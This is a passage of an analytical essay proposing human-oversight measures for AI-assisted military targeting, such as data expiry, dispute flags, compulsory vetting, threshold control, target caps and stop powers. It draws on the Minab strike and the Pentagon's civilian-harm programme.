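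The time limit would depend on how easily a site can change its use. A runway might need a new finding once a year, and an office building every three months. A force that keeps 20,000 entries and renews each one every 180 days has to renew about 111 a day. If each renewal takes four hours, that is 444 hours of work a day, which would take 56 analysts working eight hours a day, including weekends. According to the Los Angeles Times, some American intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends in the mid-2010s to update target data by hand. A force that cannot keep up with the renewals could keep fewer entries.

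Civil aviation shows that expiry dates are workable, since publishers issue new navigation data every 28 days. No armed force appears to have published a comparable rule for targets.

### Doubts that hold up a target

When an analyst doubts a target, every system that shows the target should mark it as disputed. The owner of the target's entry would then have to answer the doubt in writing before anyone could nominate the target. If the owner rejected the doubt, the commander would see both the doubt and the answer, and the analyst could appeal once to someone outside the owner's office. This would have given the analyst who noticed the school a way to affect its status.

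American intelligence agencies have long reported dissenting views to decision-makers, with mixed results. In an October 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the majority's claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not prevent the war. A doubt about a target should therefore delay the strike until someone has addressed it.

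When analysts can dispute targets, the headquarters will spend time on false alarms. If they dispute 4 per cent of 5,000 targets and each dispute takes an hour, the headquarters needs 200 hours to review them all. Some analysts may dispute every target to protect themselves, and some superiors may discourage doubts. A headquarters could detect both problems by comparing how many doubts each office raises and how many turn out to be justified.

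### Compulsory vetting

Target vetting is still optional under Pentagon doctrine, even after the Minab strike. It should be compulsory for every deliberate target, with a second check shortly before the attack. For dynamic targets, a commander could sign an exemption if waiting would endanger people or let the target escape.

Compulsory vetting could still repeat a shared error. To prevent this, a reviewer should first see the pictures without the program's label, the ranking or earlier approvals, and write down what the site appears to be. A colleague should search sources outside the targeting database, such as maps, business listings and aid agencies' reports. Software should also compare old and new satellite images of every fixed target. In the practice Albergotti describes, this comparison happens only after a reviewer notices something odd.

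These checks might add 40 minutes of work per target. In experiments, requiring people to decide before they see a machine's answer has reduced overreliance on it, but no published trial has tested all the checks together in a targeting cell.

A headquarters could measure whether its vetting works by adding target files that it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto luggage scans. If staff approve 10 of 50 false files, the best estimate is that they miss 20 per cent of such errors, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. The files should enter at the start of target development, so that the result includes mistakes that all reviewers share. They also need a technical block that prevents them from ever reaching an aircraft, because the test could otherwise cause a strike based on a false file.

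### Control over alert thresholds

The commander should choose the alert threshold. The developer should show the commander how many missed targets and false alarms to expect at several thresholds, using images from the area of operations. Everyone who sees the program's results should also see the current threshold and who approved it.

Approval of a setting should lapse when conditions change. Military Times reports that, in figures made public in 2024, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A newer model may also perform much worse in fog than in sunshine. On every shift, someone should examine a random sample of the objects the program discarded, because users will mostly complain about false alarms.

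The 18th Airborne Corps tried part of this when it let soldiers switch off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. Requiring formal approval would slow such changes, but an emergency rule could let intelligence staff change a setting at once and require the commander to confirm it within 48 hours. This rule would still have allowed the overnight retraining for Ukraine.

### A cap on the number of targets

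If reviewers have a fixed amount of time, a minimum time per review limits how many targets they can approve. Suppose twenty reviewers are on duty at all times and can spend half their time on reviews. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day for reviews. If each target needs two independent reviews of 20 minutes, the headquarters can approve at most 360 targets a day. To approve 1,000, it would need 56 reviewers on duty at all times, or 168 people in three shifts.

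The cap would make commanders choose openly between more staff and fewer strikes. It would also encourage preparation, because reviews completed before a war would not use up time on its first day. Officers could evade the cap by classifying difficult targets as simple ones that need less time, so someone outside the targeting cell would have to check a sample of the classifications.

Air traffic managers limit how many aircraft may enter a section of airspace, according to how many its controllers can handle. No armed force is known to limit its number of targets in this way. Such a limit would probably meet more resistance than any of the other measures, because it directly restricts what a commander can do.

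### The power to stop

Anyone who handles a target should be able to suspend it, but only the commander or a named deputy should be able to lift the suspension. A mistaken suspension usually delays an attack by some hours, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. In NATO, a national representative can already withdraw a country's aircraft from an attack. The proposed rule would give a similar power to an analyst who notices, for example, a playground at the target.

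After a serious mistake, the military should also pause other strikes that may share its cause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause need not halt a whole campaign. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended attacks on buildings whose use nobody had confirmed recently, while still attacking missile launchers it could see.

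The US military accepts such pauses for its own equipment. It grounded its whole Osprey fleet for about three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight service members. That was in peacetime, but during a war an enemy might invent civilian deaths to trigger a pause, so the rule should require some physical evidence, such as identifiable weapon fragments or video of the strike.

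### Logs that investigators can use

A log of what each reviewer saw and did would help investigators as well as researchers, because it would show which check failed. The log should record the software version, the threshold and the database entry used at the time, because all three may change before an inquiry begins. War on the Rocks notes that investigators in the American review of a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul could reconstruct what analysts saw and assumed. Investigators could not do the same if a program had nominated the target in a way nobody could trace.

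Storing records is a smaller problem than the effect on staff, who may write them for a future court instead of for their colleagues. Military aviation has a partial remedy. After a crash, the US Air Force conducts a confidential safety investigation to prevent further crashes, and a separate investigation for legal purposes. Militaries could divide targeting investigations in the same way, as long as they did not use the confidential one as a reason to withhold all findings from the public.

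### Three frameworks for oversight

In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum published a general framework for organising such measures for autonomous weapons. They combine three levels of control (the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern it) with the periods before, during and after deployment. The resulting grid has nine fields, and an armed force can look for empty ones to find where oversight is missing. For an alert threshold, it might find that engineers tested the setting before deployment but that nobody is responsible for reviewing its effects afterwards. The grid does not specify how much oversight is enough.

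Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, instead start from how much the machine does. They work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, but the views are their own. Their model has five levels, from software that organises data to systems that act by themselves in complex environments. Maven's ranking of strike options fits the second level, at which the person keeps primary authority but the software has already begun to frame the choice. At this level, they recommend questioning the program's assumptions and logic. They also propose understandable outputs and decision logs, as well as compulsory human checkpoints when a decision becomes risky enough. They would allow more autonomy when time is short.

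They make the useful observation that autonomy removes the delays in which people used to reflect, which supports deliberately adding some delays back. But they do not say what should trigger a checkpoint and report no test of the model. A single level also does not describe a whole chain, because a strike may involve one program that only sorts video and then another that proposes the target.

Bode's AutoPractices project maps existing practices that affect human agency and turns them into guidance for policymakers, developers and users. For an alert threshold, this means finding out whether units change it, who decides, and whether users know. This is the best protection against a rule that is not followed in practice. However, a map of existing practice cannot determine what people should do. All three frameworks also rely on armed forces to adopt them voluntarily.

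### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

The United States began introducing some of these measures before the war with Iran. The 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because US forces mistook an aid worker for a militant. In August 2022 the Pentagon approved a plan to place specialists in civilian harm throughout the armed forces, record incidents in one system, and counter the biases that lead staff to misidentify targets. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train forces and develop tools, and Congress wrote the centre into law.

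The Pentagon began dismantling its civilian-protection programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth overruled senior officers who advised him to keep it, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. The remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.

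The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan in May 2026. Al Jazeera, which relays a report by The Intercept, gives these findings:

- The Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 main objectives, although it was supposed to complete the plan by the end of 2025.
- It had stopped funding the system for recording civilian harm.
- The programme's steering committee no longer met.
- The Pentagon might be violating its own policies, which rest on federal law.

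Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon removed him, called the review a whitewash, saying it treated a deliberate shutdown as a failure to finish. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the posts had gone. He has a personal stake, but the staff figures are consistent with his account. Rose (2026) reports in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers warned the cuts endangered American troops and might be illegal.

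Nobody can say how many lives the full programme would have saved, because it never operated in full. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives an official civilian death toll for 2025 that excludes people killed in attacks on boats. That toll cannot be attributed to the cuts, because the number and type of strikes also changed.

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that after cutting these staff, the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Such a tool could help a specialist search more sources, but it is a poor replacement for one, because someone has to know which sources are missing and have enough standing to object to a strike. Rose and Allam wrote in August that the Pentagon might partly restore the civilian protection programme.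 The programme's history shows how easily a defence secretary can remove a safeguard that consists of advisers, even when Congress has written part of it into law.

### The 2026 AI strategy and the changes after Minab

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritised speed. He ordered the Pentagon to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to develop AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy gave a new board the power to waive internal requirements that are not set by law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the procedures that could hold up new technology, and judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using AI that does not do exactly what its users want. The strategy also introduced the "any lawful use" terms that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

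Hegseth also wanted to remove obstacles to sharing data, which would help people keep control, since an unconnected tool was one reason the analyst's note was lost. But staff cannot learn where a model tends to fail if it is replaced before they have used it for long. A board that can waive tests also needs a member who has something to lose if a program fails, as well as people who want it sooner.

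The Pentagon responded to the Minab strike. Yeshiva World News' *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Analysts can now use it to recheck the intelligence behind a target and to judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. In June the Pentagon introduced an effort to use AI agents for checks against public sources such as online maps. The April revision of the targeting doctrine also updated the section on how commands should limit civilian injuries and what they should consider when identifying a target.

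These changes address the right problem, but Maven cannot correct the targeting database. If Maven flags a school that the database lists as a naval building, staff using another system may still rely on the false entry until a person changes it. The Pentagon has not said publicly who must act on a warning. Because vetting remains optional in doctrine, another command may not adopt Central Command's stricter procedures.

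### An enemy that accepts less oversight

The main objection to all these measures is that an enemy without them will act faster. Ekelhof herself warned that in a major conflict, states might abandon their limits because their adversaries were willing to take more risk. A force that loses the war because it checked its targets too carefully may also fail to protect its own civilians.

How strong the objection is depends on what a delay costs.

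| Situation | Possible cost of a ten-minute delay | Checks that are still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A missile approaches a ship | The ship and its crew | Limits on area and target type, set beforehand |
| Troops come under fire from a house | Soldiers' lives | Confirm the source of fire and look for civilians |
| A missile launcher prepares to fire | The launch, or the launcher's escape | Check live video and keep the power to stop |
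| A wanted commander is about to leave a compound | Perhaps months of searching | The same, plus advice on political consequences |
| A headquarters or relay station has stood there for weeks | Usually nothing | All of them |

Suppose sensors find 100 vehicles that look like missile launchers, and four are civilian trucks. An immediate attack destroys 96 launchers and four trucks. A ten-minute check would identify three of the trucks, but 15 per cent of the vehicles would drive away in the meantime. The force would then destroy about 82 launchers and probably the remaining truck. Whether sparing three trucks is worth letting 14 launchers escape depends on what those launchers can hit. If the 100 objects were buildings, the same check would spare three civilian buildings without letting any military target escape. Many checks cause no delay, because staff can do them while a bomber is in the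 air or a ship is moving into range.

Faster strikes don't necessarily win wars either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 13,000 targets were struck in Iran within a month, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A military therefore has to show that speed is an advantage for each kind of target rather than assume it, although this case doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have succeeded. A force in a hurry is also easier to fool with decoys and false data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to use against AI.

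The objection still applies in a war between major powers, with thousands of mobile military targets a day. A War on the Rocks essay concludes that oversight has to be redesigned for that pace, and that allied governments should agree now which judgments remain human. It also suggests using AI as a "live red team" that constantly looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons against a proposed strike. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. An AI critic that reads the same database as the targeting program would also repeat the errors in that database.

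Armed forces will relax some checks in an emergency even if the rules forbid it. They can limit the damage by deciding beforehand which checks a commander may drop, for which kinds of targets and for how long. For example, an exemption might cover launchers but never buildings, and expire after 72 hours.

### The relay station, reviewed again

Suppose the analyst who made decision 4 in the relay strike was wrong, and the mast still carries some of the town's calls. Under the original procedure, everyone after that decision relied on the mistake. The new procedure would give the staff several chances to find it:

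1. **Database entry.** The office responsible for communications sites has recorded the mast as "shared before the invasion, present use unconfirmed". Nobody may nominate it until that changes.
2. **Selection.** A program proposes the relay as the weakest link in the air-defence network. An analyst also examines the next five links and a few that the program discarded, and agrees with the choice.
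3. **Present use.** A second analyst sees army vehicles and encrypted signals, and concludes that the mast is purely military. The procedure also requires a source on civilian use. Since the town belongs to an ally, the analyst asks its telephone company, which does not reply at once.
4. **Review.** A reviewer who has seen neither the label nor the conclusion looks at the pictures and writes "communications mast, possibly shared".
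5. **Doubt.** A signals specialist notices that some phones in the town still connect through the mast. This marks the target as disputed. The telephone company then confirms that its equipment is running in the same hut.
6. **Validation.** The board accepts the relay as a military objective but records that a strike would cut off emergency calls. It asks for a way to avoid this.
7. **Means.** The guided bomb would have destroyed both sets of equipment. A specialist proposes jamming the military link for two nights, which is all that the commander's objective requires, and keeping the bomb in reserve.
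8. **Approval.** The commander weighs the phones against the danger to the jamming aircraft, which must fly closer than a bomber. She chooses jamming and records why. Her approval expires after the second night.
9. **Execution.** An officer monitors whether the batteries still receive radar data and whether the town's phones work. The officer and the aircrew can both stop the mission.

The extra checks might take ten hours of staff time over three days. The relay has been on the hill for weeks, so the checks delay nothing. They could still fail if the telephone company never answered and the specialist noticed nothing. Even then, the commander would at least know that the mast's civilian use was unconfirmed, and could not treat the company's silence as proof that the town had lost its phones.

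The staff can't make such an inquiry about the truck-mounted relay that a drone spots at noon. Its civilian use is a much smaller concern, because the army brought the truck with it. A reviewer who hasn't seen the program's label can identify the relay from live video while another officer looks for people on the road and a planner selects a weapon, which might take five minutes. If the truck reaches the town before they finish, the staff have to estimate the danger to civilians again, and the commander may have to let the truck go.
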